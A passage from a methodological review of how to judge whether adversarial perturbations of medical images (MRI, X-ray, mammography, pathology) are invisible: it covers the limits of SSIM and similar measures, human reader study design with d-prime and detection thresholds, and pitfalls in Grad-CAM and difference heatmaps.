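SSIM has had most of its success with photographs. In *A study of why we need to reassess full reference image quality* (Breger, Biguri and colleagues, 2024), specialists from several fields collected cases where SSIM and PSNR are misleading for medical images. The cases cover MRI, CT, X-ray, digital pathology, optical coherence tomography (a scan used on the retina) and photoacoustic imaging, which combines light and ultrasound. The team included at least one person who worked with each type of image.

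One comparison starts with a single MRI scan damaged in five ways, all with the same PSNR. It uses both SSIM and LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images. A lower LPIPS means the images are more alike.

| Damage to the scan | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast enhancement | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Brightness change | 22.6 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Hole | 22.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
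| Random noise | 22.6 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| JPEG compression | 22.6 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The scan with a hole in it has the highest SSIM of the five, although part of the anatomy is missing. SSIM is averaged over the whole image, so a small hole barely lowers it. LPIPS does slightly better because it rates the hole as worse than the contrast and brightness changes, but still as much less serious than noise.

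These are large changes. A PSNR of 22.6 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 19 grey levels out of 255, around two and a half times the largest budget that Bortsova and colleagues tried. The table therefore shows how the measures rank obvious damage, but gives little evidence of how they rank noise that people can barely see. The authors also chose the table's examples to show failures, so we can't tell from them how often SSIM goes wrong.

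Breger and colleagues cite two studies, one of them their own, in which experts including radiologists rated medical images and the most common similarity measures performed poorly on the tasks. They also list earlier reports of SSIM's limits in medicine, including one by Pambrun and Noumeir from 2015. Studies that use expert ratings are hard to repeat because patient images are difficult to publish and the ratings take a lot of time. Until they released their own set of photoacoustic images, Breger and colleagues knew of no public database of medical images with expert ratings, although developers of measures for photographs have had several databases of rated images for years.

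### Rating quality and noticing a change

Even a high correlation between SSIM and radiologists' ratings wouldn't show that SSIM can identify invisible changes. Studies of image quality usually include damage ranging from slight to severe, and a measure can correlate highly with the ratings just by separating slight damage from severe damage.

Suppose radiologists rate 100 scans, 50 with heavy blur and 50 with faint noise. The radiologists and SSIM both score every blurred scan below every noisy one, but within each group the SSIM scores are unrelated to the ratings. The rank correlation over all 100 scans would be about 0.75, even though SSIM would be no better than chance at predicting how radiologists rank the scans with faint noise, the only ones that resemble adversarial images.

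Rating a scan's quality is also a different task from noticing a change in it. A radiologist who rates a scan is judging whether it is good enough to use, and may give full marks to one with visible grain. *Quantifying image quality in graphics*, an overview of the subject for computer graphics, likewise says that a viewer can see a distortion without objecting to it. It adds that most observers find slight changes in brightness and contrast very hard to notice, but most similarity measures count them as errors.

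In the dental study by Krylova and colleagues, seven dentists rated 132 X-rays without knowing whether each was an original or a compressed version. They judged 84 to be optimal for diagnosis, 35 adequate and 13 poor but usable, and they rejected none. They then compared originals with compressed versions in an unblinded test, and only one image changed category, moving to a better one. The authors add that where the dentists found minor changes, these didn't reduce the diagnostic information, so the dentists may well have seen some of the changes. The result supports the claim that compression left the images fit for diagnosis, which matters to a clinic, but doesn't establish that it was invisible.

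Visibility also depends on how people view an image. A faint grain that can't be seen on a phone might be easy to see on a diagnostic monitor. In that study, some dentists used a computer monitor and others a smartphone, and they could zoom in as far as the device allowed. SSIM would be the same for all of them because it doesn't account for screen brightness, viewing distance or zoom.

An SSIM threshold for invisibility would have to come from an experiment that tests what people notice. In *Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm*, Flynn, Ward and colleagues (2013) looked for the SSIM values at which participants in a web-based pilot study began to perceive distortions. A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that people can reliably detect. For a medical attack, the equivalent experiment would use the scans in question, the attack's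 noise and the people who normally read such scans.

### Where SSIM is useful

SSIM is still useful because it takes very little computation and gives the same answer every time. Bortsova and colleagues could look at only a subset of their images, but they calculated SSIM for all 69,008 test images, at six budgets and with two attacks. That comes to more than 800,000 image pairs for each model design, which is more than any group of radiologists could view.

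SSIM is good for finding images that an attack has badly damaged. If most images in a test set score 0.98 and a few score 0.70, someone should look at those few before calling the attack subtle. The cause may be harmless, such as a slight brightening of a black background, or it may be a bug in the attack code. A high score does not justify skipping the inspection of an image.

SSIM can also rank budgets when the X-rays, attack and software stay the same, because a larger budget will then normally give a lower SSIM and a more visible change. An evaluator can then use SSIM to choose a few budgets to show to human readers instead of testing dozens.

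The ranking is less reliable between different attacks. In results from Nakajima and colleagues, an attack by Gao and colleagues changed the pixels more than PGD did, with a mean PSNR of 43.5 dB against 44.6 dB, but its mean SSIM was only slightly higher, at 0.989 against 0.988. The two measures disagree about which attack altered the photographs more, and neither shows which change a viewer would notice first. Comparisons between smooth and textured types of image are even less reliable.

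An evaluator can also set an SSIM threshold for their own test set by showing readers a sample of altered images at several perturbation budgets and finding the SSIM below which they begin to detect the change. The evaluator can then use SSIM to screen the rest of the test set for images whose changes readers would probably detect. The threshold is valid only for the kind of image, attack, viewing conditions and SSIM settings used to find it. It also needs to be checked on images not used to set it, because a threshold tends to look more accurate than it really is on the sample it was tuned to.

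### Other similarity measures

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to SSIM. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the information in the original a viewer could still extract from the altered copy. The feature similarity index (FSIM) focuses on features such as edges, which matter a great deal to human vision. HaarPSI compares patterns of light and dark at several scales. LPIPS uses a neural network, by default AlexNet, which was trained on everyday photographs.

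VIF and FSIM might detect a loss of fine detail or sharp edges that a single average SSIM obscures. SSIM can also drop sharply if an image moves by a pixel, whereas LPIPS tolerates small shifts, which helps when two scans don't line up perfectly. Breger and colleagues consider this tolerance an advantage in medicine, but they warn that nobody has rigorously tested LPIPS on medical images.

Using a different measure doesn't remove the need for a threshold either. An evaluator who reports an LPIPS of 0.01 still has to show that people can't see a change with that score. Such a change may be visible, since in the table of MRI damage a contrast enhancement and a brightness change both scored 0.01 despite a typical error of 19 grey levels.

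*Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (2024) tested whether modern measures have thresholds like those of human vision for simple transformations, such as rotation, and for changes in illumination. Because each measure has its own scale, the researchers first converted the scores to a common one, using a database of human ratings and a visibility threshold measured in people. They could then compare, for example, the largest rotation that falls below each measure's threshold with the largest that people fail to notice. None of the measures matched human thresholds. The study did not test adversarial noise, but it shows that a measure can draw on human ratings and still have the wrong visibility threshold.

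An attacker can also build the measure into the attack, as Pochimireddy and colleagues did with SSIM. The same can be done with LPIPS, perhaps more easily. LPIPS is a neural network, so an attacker can calculate its gradients and adjust the pixels to keep the LPIPS score low while increasing the diagnostic model's error. People may still be able to see the resulting changes, even though the score is low.

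An evaluator should find out which similarity measures the attack used to build the perturbation. A measure the attack didn't use is better evidence than one it did, though not fully independent, since similarity measures often miss the same kinds of change. Reporting VIF, FSIM and LPIPS alongside SSIM makes a change less likely to go undetected, but good scores on all four are still weaker evidence of invisibility than a radiologist examining the image and seeing no change.

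## Testing visibility with human readers

In a reader study, people judge images without knowing which ones an attacker has altered. This tests directly whether people can see the change, which a similarity score can't do. The result depends on who the readers are, what they look at and what they know beforehand, so two studies of the same attack could reach opposite conclusions.

### Designing the study

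The choice of readers depends on the kind of change. Content edits need clinicians who regularly read that type of scan, because spotting an implausible lesion may take experience with real ones. Expertise may matter less for noise. Oostveen, Boedeker and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual thresholds for differences in CT noise texture*, found that radiologists were no better than trainees in imaging science and medical physics at telling two noise textures apart.

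A visibility test needs more than one reader, because a change that one radiologist misses every time may be obvious to another. In *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* (Wang, Manassi and colleagues, 2022), seven radiologists rated how real a set of CT lesions looked, and saw some of the images twice. A radiologist's errors on the first showing correlated at 0.56 with their own errors on the second, but at only 0.22 with other radiologists' errors.

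What the readers see, and what they have to do, determines which meaning of "visible" the study tests.

| What readers see | Their task | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original and altered image side by side | pick the altered one | whether the change is visible in comparison |
| Two images alternating in the same place | say whether anything flickers | the same, in conditions that favour the reader |
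| One image | say whether someone has altered it | whether the change is noticeable without the original |
| One image | make a diagnosis | whether the change affects the diagnosis |

The alternating display is usually the most sensitive, because even a faint difference can appear as movement. It also needs some pairs of identical images, or a reader could score perfectly by always reporting a flicker.

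A further problem in studies of diagnosis is that a radiologist who has seen the clean scan may remember it. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*. Ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams, and each saw each exam only once, at one of nine blur levels chosen at random. A statistical model then separated the effect of the blur from the difficulty of the exam and the habits of the reader. The blur had no effect on how the radiologists judged soft tissue lesions such as masses, so a severe change can leave the diagnosis intact. A study of an attack could avoid the memory problem by showing half the readers the clean version of each scan and the other half the altered one.

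Readers who know that some images are altered will look for signs of it, so they will probably catch more altered images than a radiologist in a clinic would, and wrongly suspect more clean ones. A study can measure detection both with and without this knowledge by first asking readers for a diagnosis, then asking whether anything looked odd, and then explaining what the study is about.

Readers should be able to zoom in and adjust the display window as they would at work. Otherwise, the results can't support claims about radiologists in normal practice. The researchers should report the monitor and its calibration, the room lighting, the image size and the window settings.

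Time limits also vary. Wang and colleagues showed each CT lesion for at most five seconds, enough for a first impression but perhaps not for a careful search. They also told readers that half the images were artificial. An even mix is efficient because it gives researchers equal information about both kinds of image, but it encourages readers to suspect far more images than they would in a hospital, where almost every scan is genuine.

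### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

When readers judge one image at a time, a study needs both the hit rate, which is the share of altered images that the reader calls altered, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that the reader calls altered.

Suppose two readers each judge 100 altered and 100 clean images. A suspicious reader flags 70 of the altered images and 60 of the clean ones, while a cautious reader flags 40 of the altered images and 5 of the clean ones. The suspicious reader catches more altered images largely because he flags most images of either kind, so the cautious reader is better at telling the two apart.

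The measure d-prime combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The suspicious reader has a d-prime of 0.52 − 0.25, or 0.27. The cautious reader has −0.25 − (−1.64), or 1.39. A d-prime of 0 means that the reader can't tell altered images from clean ones. If the normal-curve model fits, d-prime doesn't depend on how readily someone says "altered".

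The formula cannot be used when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of images flagged and 1 to the total number of images before calculating each rate.

In the CT lesion study by Wang and colleagues, radiologists had a mean d-prime of 0.27, the same as the suspicious reader, compared with 0.18 for untrained observers. When half the images are altered, a reader with a d-prime of 0.27 and no bias towards either answer would judge about 55% of images correctly.

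### Five radiologists and edited mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran one of the most detailed reader studies of adversarial medical images, in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms or remove it from mammograms of patients with cancer. In a GAN, one neural network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

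The edits changed the answer of a model trained to detect breast cancer for 251 of the 363 images (69.1%) it had first classified correctly. The answer changed for 42 of 44 cancer images (95.5%) and 209 of 319 healthy images (65.5%).

The readers were four breast imaging radiologists with 7 to 14 years of experience and one trainee with less than a year. They labelled each mammogram as real, not real or unsure, without making a diagnosis, and they could not go back to an earlier image. The study had five sessions:

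1. The readers looked at 100 clean images, knowing that they were clean.
2. They judged another 100 clean images, without knowing whether any were altered.
3. They judged 436 images, half of them altered.
4. They studied 100 training examples, each showing a clean image, its altered version and the difference between them.
5. They judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

Suspicion alone can lead readers to call many clean images fake. In session 2, three of the five readers called at least 40% of the images fake, although every one was clean.

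The next table compares Session 3, before training, with Session 5, after training. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy rather than false alarm rates, and an "unsure" answer to a clean image counts as an error. The false alarm rates below are therefore upper limits, and the d-prime values calculated from them are low estimates.

| Reader (years of experience) | Hits before | False alarms before | d′ before | Hits after | False alarms after | d′ after |
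|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 6% | 1.0 | 30% | 15% | 0.5 |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 35% | 0.4 | 65% | 51% | 0.4 |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 0% | over 2 | 51% | 3% | 1.9 |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 6% | 2.1 | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 39% | 0.1 | 27% | 35% | −0.2 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that readers identified 29% to 71% of the altered images in Session 3. This range is a poor guide to who could tell altered images from clean ones, because it leaves out false alarms. Reader 5 found more altered images than Reader 3, but she flagged clean images almost as often as altered ones, so her answers carried little information. Reader 3 found only about a third of the altered images but hardly ever flagged a clean one, so an image she flagged was very probably altered.

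These figures don't clearly show a general benefit from the training, though Zhou and colleagues consider it promising. Reader 2 found more altered images afterwards only because she had become more suspicious of every image. Reader 1's false alarms may have risen too, though her "unsure" answers also went up, from 2% to 6%. Only Reader 3 judged more images correctly overall, going from 67% to 75%.

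Taking more time didn't help either. The researchers set no time limit, and in Session 3 the readers averaged between 7 and 19 seconds per image. Reader 4 was the fastest and most accurate, and Reader 5 was the slowest and least accurate.

Zhou and colleagues made the edited images at two resolutions, 1728 by 1408 pixels and 1024 by 832. All five readers saw the larger images, but only Readers 1 and 2 saw the smaller ones. Before training, Reader 1's hit rate was 29% on the larger images and 61% on the smaller, while Reader 2's was 51% and 31%. Both readers were better at telling the smaller images apart. Reader 1's d-prime was 1.0 on the larger images and about 1.8 on the smaller. Reader 2's was 0.4 and 0.9, even though her hit rate was lower on the smaller images, because her false alarm rate was 8% on those and 35% on the larger. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the high-resolution edits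 were more convincing, but this comparison is based on only two readers.

In a clinic where alterations are rare, even good readers would flag more clean images than altered ones. If 10 of 1,000 mammograms were altered and Reader 4 kept her rates from Session 3, she would flag about 7 of the 10, along with nearly 60 of the 990 clean ones.

These rates do not apply to noise-like perturbations. Readers can look for tissue that seems out of place in a content edit, but whether they see noise depends much more on the screen, the zoom and the perturbation budget. The readers may also have recognised traces of the GAN rather than the edit itself, because the clean mammograms had not gone through the same software.

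Zhou and colleagues suggest that experts may catch noise attacks easily, since the model's wrong answer won't match what the image shows. This works only if an expert looks at the image, and it would reveal the faulty diagnosis, not the noise itself.

### When readers do no better than chance

In a two-choice test, the reader sees a clean and an altered image and has to pick the altered one. Guessing gives 50% correct on average. If a reader is right in 55 of 100 trials, the result isn't significantly better than chance, and a paper might conclude that the change is invisible.

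The result doesn't justify that conclusion. The 95% interval runs from about 45% to 64%, so the reader's true rate could be 64%. Someone who sees the change in 28% of the pairs and guesses on the rest would average 64%. In a smaller study with 11 correct out of 20, the interval is wider, from 34% to 74%, and a reader who often sees the change could easily score too low to reach significance. Treating a non-significant result as proof of invisibility would therefore favor studies with fewer trials.

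In *Discovering Digital Tumor Signatures*, five radiologists tried to tell synthetic images of liver lesions from originals. The paper gives 35% to 65% correct as the range expected from guessing, which implies about 40 images per reader. The radiologists averaged 63.5%, and the paper concludes that they could not tell the images apart with sufficient confidence. But five readers guessing at random should average close to 50%. If their roughly 200 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 63.5% would run from about 57% to 70%. The answers were probably not fully independent, since the same images can mislead several readers, but the average suggests that the radiologists had some ability to spot the synthetic ones.

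To support a claim of invisibility, researchers need to set a margin before collecting data, which is the highest detection rate they would still accept as invisible for the intended use. With a margin of 60% correct, which corresponds to seeing the change in one pair out of five, the claim holds only if the whole confidence interval lies below 60%. A score of 130 out of 260 would pass, with an interval of 44% to 56%, but a score of 55 out of 100 would fail because its interval extends above 60%.

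If readers can't see the change, a study needs about 260 trials to have a 90% chance of meeting the 60% margin, and about 1,050 to have the same chance of meeting the stricter 55% margin.

Those trials should involve many images and several readers, with results reported separately for each reader and each image. If nine readers guess and a tenth sees the change every time, the average accuracy is 55%, which looks close to chance. An attack that is obvious on a tenth of the images and invisible on the rest would produce the same average.

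### Measuring a detection threshold

Researchers can look for the point at which a change becomes visible instead of testing one budget. Oostveen and colleagues did this for the texture of CT noise, which depends on how the scanner's software reconstructs the image. They described each texture by its noise power spectrum, which records how much of the noise is coarse and how much is fine.

In each trial, the observer saw a reference patch of noise and two options, and had to choose the option whose texture matched the reference. The matching option showed the same texture in a new random pattern, and the other had a slightly different texture. The difference became smaller after three correct answers in a row and larger after one mistake. This procedure, called a staircase, settles at the difference where the observer has a 50% chance of giving three correct answers in a row. If p is the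 chance of one correct answer, then p³ = 0.5, so p is about 0.79, which Oostveen and colleagues treat as the 80% threshold.

Each run ended after the staircase had changed direction 12 times, and the researchers averaged the values at the last eight turns. The imaging trainees repeated every run six times, and the first run didn't count. Everyone worked in dim light on a calibrated diagnostic monitor.

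Starting from a texture typical of body scans, observers could detect a shift as small as 0.2 line pairs per centimetre in the peak of the spectrum, but they needed a shift of 0.4 for the finer texture of lung scans. Of 32 radiologists, 17 performed within the range of the five trainees and 12 needed a larger difference. The radiologists had less practice at the task, which may explain some of the gap.

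The same method would work for an attack if the perturbation budget were raised and lowered instead of the texture. The reader would see the clean scan as a reference, then choose between an identical copy and the altered version. Oostveen and colleagues used patches of noise without anatomy, so their thresholds don't apply to attacks.

Readers can still detect a change at the budget set by an 80% threshold. A reader who scores 80% in a two-choice test may be seeing the change in 60% of the pairs and guessing on the others. A claim of invisibility therefore needs a separate test at a lower budget, with its own margin.

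### Studies of noise-like perturbations

Reader studies that test whether people can detect noise-like perturbations in medical images seem to be rare. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) reports one. The researchers attacked each of three image tiles of kidney cancer tissue with PGD at 50 strengths, from 0 to 0.5. A doctor who didn't know the strengths labelled every tile "noise detectable" or "no noise detectable", and the researchers fitted a curve to the answers. The detection threshold was 0.19 for noise made against a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and 0.13 for noise made against a vision transformer, a newer design.

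These thresholds are far above the strengths the attack needed. At a strength of 0.0015, the ResNet's AUC for identifying the cancer subtype had already fallen from 0.96 to 0.43. The threshold is more than 100 times higher, so the noise at 0.0015 would still be invisible even if the threshold were badly wrong.

However, if the strengths are on the usual scale from 0 to 1, 0.0015 is less than half a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale, so saving the tile as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the perturbation.

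The thresholds are also too uncertain to serve as limits for other studies. They come from one doctor who viewed the same three tiles repeatedly. Only a strength of 0 gives a clean image, so there were too few clean tiles to estimate a false alarm rate. A doctor with the same eyesight but more reluctance to say "detectable" would have produced a higher threshold.

Outside medicine, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) tested how often people notice that an image has been perturbed. Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones fairly consistently. The paper gives the larger budget as "4.8", which may be a misprint for 4 and 8 grey levels out of 255, two of the budgets used elsewhere in the study. Either reading suggests that perturbations at the common budget of 8/255 can't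 be assumed invisible, even to people without medical training.

Recent medical papers more often rely on something other than a detection test. For *When Background Matters* (2026), three medical interns rated on a five-point scale how well altered images preserved the quality of the originals. The paper presents this rating as a way to ensure that the changes are imperceptible to clinicians, but a quality rating doesn't show whether the interns noticed a change. *VSF-Med* (2025) uses an SSIM threshold "to ensure human imperceptibility", but it requires a score of 0.85 or less, which, as written, rejects the images that changed least.

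Other researchers test whether the alteration changes a clinician's diagnosis. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) altered X-rays with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images when the task was to detect one condition, a partly collapsed lung, and for 73.8% when the task covered many diseases.

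The clinician may still have noticed that some images looked different. Where the interpretation changed, as it did for about a quarter of the images in the many-disease test, the attack may have edited the image's content. Pal and colleagues call the assessment an initial one and want more radiologists to repeat it. Such a study should also have each radiologist read some clean X-rays twice, because people sometimes interpret the same unaltered image differently the second time.

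## Making heatmaps and judging what they show

Reader studies can show that people miss a change, but not what the change did inside the model. Papers usually illustrate that with coloured images called "heatmaps". They use the word for both difference maps, which show the changed pixels, and saliency heatmaps, which show the regions credited for the model's output. Neither measures whether a person can see the change. For example, two models given the same altered X-ray will usually produce different saliency heatmaps, even though the X-ray a radiologist sees is the same.

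### Difference maps and colour scales

A difference map is the altered image minus the clean one, pixel by pixel. Its values are positive where the attack brightened a pixel and negative where it darkened one. A signed map shows both, usually in two colours with a neutral shade for no change. An absolute map drops the sign, so unchanged pixels are black and larger changes are brighter.

Small changes look black on an absolute map, so authors amplify them. The table gives the brightness, out of 255, of the pixel that changed most.

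| Largest change (grey levels) | No amplification | Multiplied by 10 | Stretched to the map's own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 255 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 255 |
| 50 | 50 | 255 (cut off) | 255 |

In the last column, a change of one grey level looks as strong as a change of 50. Many plotting programs stretch maps this way by default. A blue-to-red colour scheme adds to the effect because it shows the largest difference in bright red, however small. A difference map therefore needs a colour bar marked in grey levels, and every map in a figure should use the same scale.

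In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues print each perturbation as a separate picture between the clean and altered images, with no scale in the caption. In their experiments, PGD needed a budget of only 1/255 to cut accuracy below 0.5% on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. A change that small would look black at its true size, so any pattern in a map of it is visible only because the change has been amplified.

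Difference maps are useful for checking an experiment. With FGSM, nearly every pixel should show a change of the same size. If an attack is supposed to stay inside a lesion, the map should be black everywhere outside it. If the outlines of ribs appear, the two images may be misaligned, or someone may have resized only one of them. For a content edit, the map shows where the attacker inserted or removed tissue.

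### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. One filter might respond to sharp edges, for example, and another to hazy patches. The calculation has seven steps:

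1. Choose a class, such as pneumonia, and take the model's raw score for it, before the model converts its scores into probabilities.
2. Choose a layer, usually the last convolutional one, and record its feature maps.
3. For every cell in every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how much the class score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
4. Average the gradients within each feature map. This gives one weight per map.
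5. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together.
6. Set negative values to zero, because they count against the class.
7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the image in colour.

In symbols, with y for the class score, A for a feature map and Z for the number of cells in it:

weight of map k = (1/Z) × sum over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ

heatmap = max(0, weight₁ × A₁ + weight₂ × A₂ + …)

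Suppose a network has two feature maps, each 2 by 2. One has a 4 in the top left corner, the other has a 4 in the bottom right, and all other cells are 0. The table shows the heatmaps for three pairs of weights.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Heatmap, weights 0.5 and 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
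| Heatmap, weights 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Heatmap, weights 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

When the weights change from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.5), the peak moves to the opposite corner, although the features are the same. A reader who saw only the heatmaps might conclude that the network had detected a new feature in the bottom right.

In the last row, both weights are a tenth of their original size, so the evidence for the class is ten times weaker. Software often divides each heatmap by its own maximum before colouring it. This turns both the last row and the row for the original weights into 1 and 0.2, so the two pictures are identical.

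The heatmap's grid is also coarse. ResNet-50, which many of these studies use, has final feature maps of 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the original scan was 2,240 pixels wide, each cell covers 320 pixels of that width. Enlarging the grid turns the cells into smooth blobs that look more precise than they are. A lung nodule can be much smaller than a cell, in which case the heatmap can't show whether the cell's score comes from the nodule or from the tissue beside it.

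### Choosing the class, layer and scale

When comparing heatmaps of a clean image and an altered one, the most important choice is probably which class to draw them for. Suppose the attack changes the model's answer from pneumonia to normal. Drawing the pneumonia heatmap for both images shows whether the evidence for pneumonia moved. An evaluator can instead draw the heatmap for the class the model predicted, which is pneumonia for the clean image and normal for the altered one. Those heatmaps might differ even if the attack barely changed the network's features, because different features support the two answers.

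In some networks, Grad-CAM's weights depend only on the chosen class. The standard ResNet-50, for example, averages each of its final feature maps and combines the averages using fixed weights for each class. Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM recovers those fixed weights, so a swap like the one in the example can only come from drawing the heatmap for a different class. If the class stays the same, any shift in the heatmap comes from the feature maps.

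The extreme case is a model with a single output, a score for pneumonia, where a low score means normal. The heatmap for normal uses the same numbers with the signs reversed, so step 6 removes the cells that it kept for pneumonia. The two heatmaps therefore can't overlap, even on an unaltered image. An evaluator who wants to show the predicted classes should draw heatmaps of both classes for the original and altered images, four in all, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of switching class.

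The heatmaps for both images should come from the same layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that in a ResNet, Grad-CAM became much worse at telling classes apart as they moved from deep layers to shallow ones. Earlier layers give finer grids, so people may be tempted to choose the layer that produces the most striking picture.

Both heatmaps need the same colour scale, and the largest raw value in each should appear beside it. A shared scale would show the tenfold fall in the example. Some methods produce negative values, and authors must decide whether to keep them, drop them or ignore the sign. This choice can change the result considerably.

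### Scores for comparing heatmaps

Most papers compare heatmaps by eye, but several scores can also measure how similar they are. Rank correlation sorts the cells of each heatmap from weakest to strongest and measures how well the two orders agree. A score of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Overlap of the top regions takes the strongest cells in each heatmap, perhaps the top tenth, and divides the number of cells the two sets share by the number in either set. If a radiologist has outlined the lesion, an evaluator can also measure what share of the heatmap lies inside the outline.

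The table gives these scores for the 2 by 2 example, with the lesion in the top left corner. It also gives the L2 distance, here measured between two heatmaps.

| Score | Peak moves to the opposite corner | Both weights fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.78 | 1 |
| Overlap of the strongest cell | 0 | 1 |
| Overlap of the two strongest cells | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the heatmap inside the lesion | from 83% to 17% | stays at 83% |
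| L2 distance between raw values | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The rank correlation is high even though the peak moved, because two of the four cells are zero in both heatmaps. Real heatmaps with large blank areas can have the same problem. The overlap score goes from 0 to 1 depending on how many cells count as the top region, so researchers should choose that number before looking at the results. Only the L2 distance shows the tenfold fall, and even that would not show it if software had scaled each heatmap to its own maximum.

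It is better to calculate these scores on the heatmap's original grid than on the enlarged picture. A 7 by 7 heatmap contains 49 values. Enlarging it to 224 by 224 gives 50,176, and a significance test that treats them as independent will make almost any correlation look significant.

The lesion score needs a baseline, because even a heatmap spread evenly over the image would place 5% of its credit inside a lesion that fills 5% of the area. A low score on clean images may also be due to the classifier rather than the heatmap. If the classifier has learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate heatmap should highlight the label. But heatmap methods are also imprecise. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports on a comparison in which all seven saliency methods tested did worse than radiologists at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays.

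Some papers compute SSIM between the two heatmaps. This number is separate from the SSIM of the images, so a paper that gives both should label them clearly. SSIM is also a weak test for Grad-CAM heatmaps, because its usual 11 by 11 pixel window fits inside a single 32-pixel cell and so mostly compares smooth patches of colour. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps from before and after. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's heatmaps seemed about as stable as those of two methods that barely respond to the weights, although other comparisons showed that Grad-CAM did respond.

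### Heatmaps of attacked medical images

Ma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 models for retinal disease, chest X-rays and skin cancer, and drew Grad-CAM heatmaps before and after each attack. In their medical examples, the highlighted area moved from the lesion to regions unrelated to the diagnosis. In a photograph of a cat, it only moved from the ear to the face. They use this contrast to explain why software could easily detect the altered medical images. Detectors trained on the network's internal features separated altered images from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98 for every attack they tried.

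The evidence for the shift is a set of example images, with no overlap score or count of how often it happened. Interpreting the shift also depends on which class each heatmap explains. Each of these models had two classes, so a successful attack on a diseased image always produced the answer "no disease" or its equivalent. If the second heatmap shows the support for that answer, there is no reason to expect it to highlight the lesion. In a photo of a cat, by contrast, the face may well support a wrong answer that names another animal.

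*Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021) reports a similar shift for tissue slides. The saliency maps emphasised useful areas such as tumour cells on clean slides, but looked clearly different on attacked ones. The paper also tracked the network's internal features during the attack. The altered image's features started among those of tumour images and gradually moved to a group close to those of healthy images. This movement is better evidence than the heatmaps that the attack imitated the other class rather than merely disrupting the image.

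Other results make the shift harder to interpret. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) attacked five networks of different sizes with FGSM and PGD, using chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. The table shows accuracy under PGD for a small five-layer network and for ResNet-50, at the perturbation budget where the networks differed most.

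| Images | Small network, clean | Small network, attacked | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 96.4% | 88.4% | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| Skin images | 96.4% | 92.6% | 95.2% | 43.6% |
| Retinal scans | 96.3% | 78.4% | 95.2% | 36.1% |

The small network's saliency maps concentrated on the regions of interest and changed little under attack, as Rodriguez and colleagues would expect from a robust model. But some of ResNet-50's maps also changed very little, although its accuracy collapsed. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 relies on patterns only weakly related to the disease, which a small perturbation can exploit without moving the highlighted regions.

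That may be right, but it means that a stable map could come from either a model that resisted the attack or one that failed. The stability is more surprising because they drew each map for the predicted class. When the prediction changed, the map showed a different class, and that alone could have changed the map.

They then trained the networks on attacked images to make them more robust. After this training, ResNet-50's heatmaps were more concentrated on the relevant anatomy than those of the much smaller ResNet-8. Yet ResNet-8 was more accurate under attack on chest X-rays (82.1% against 61.1%) and skin images (82.4% against 74.9%). ResNet-50 did better only on retinal scans. So a heatmap focused on the right place doesn't reliably indicate how well a model withstands an attack.

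### Changing the heatmap but not the prediction

A shifted heatmap does not necessarily explain a changed prediction, because attackers can deliberately shift the heatmap while leaving the prediction unchanged. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten explanation methods on eight models, using skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans.

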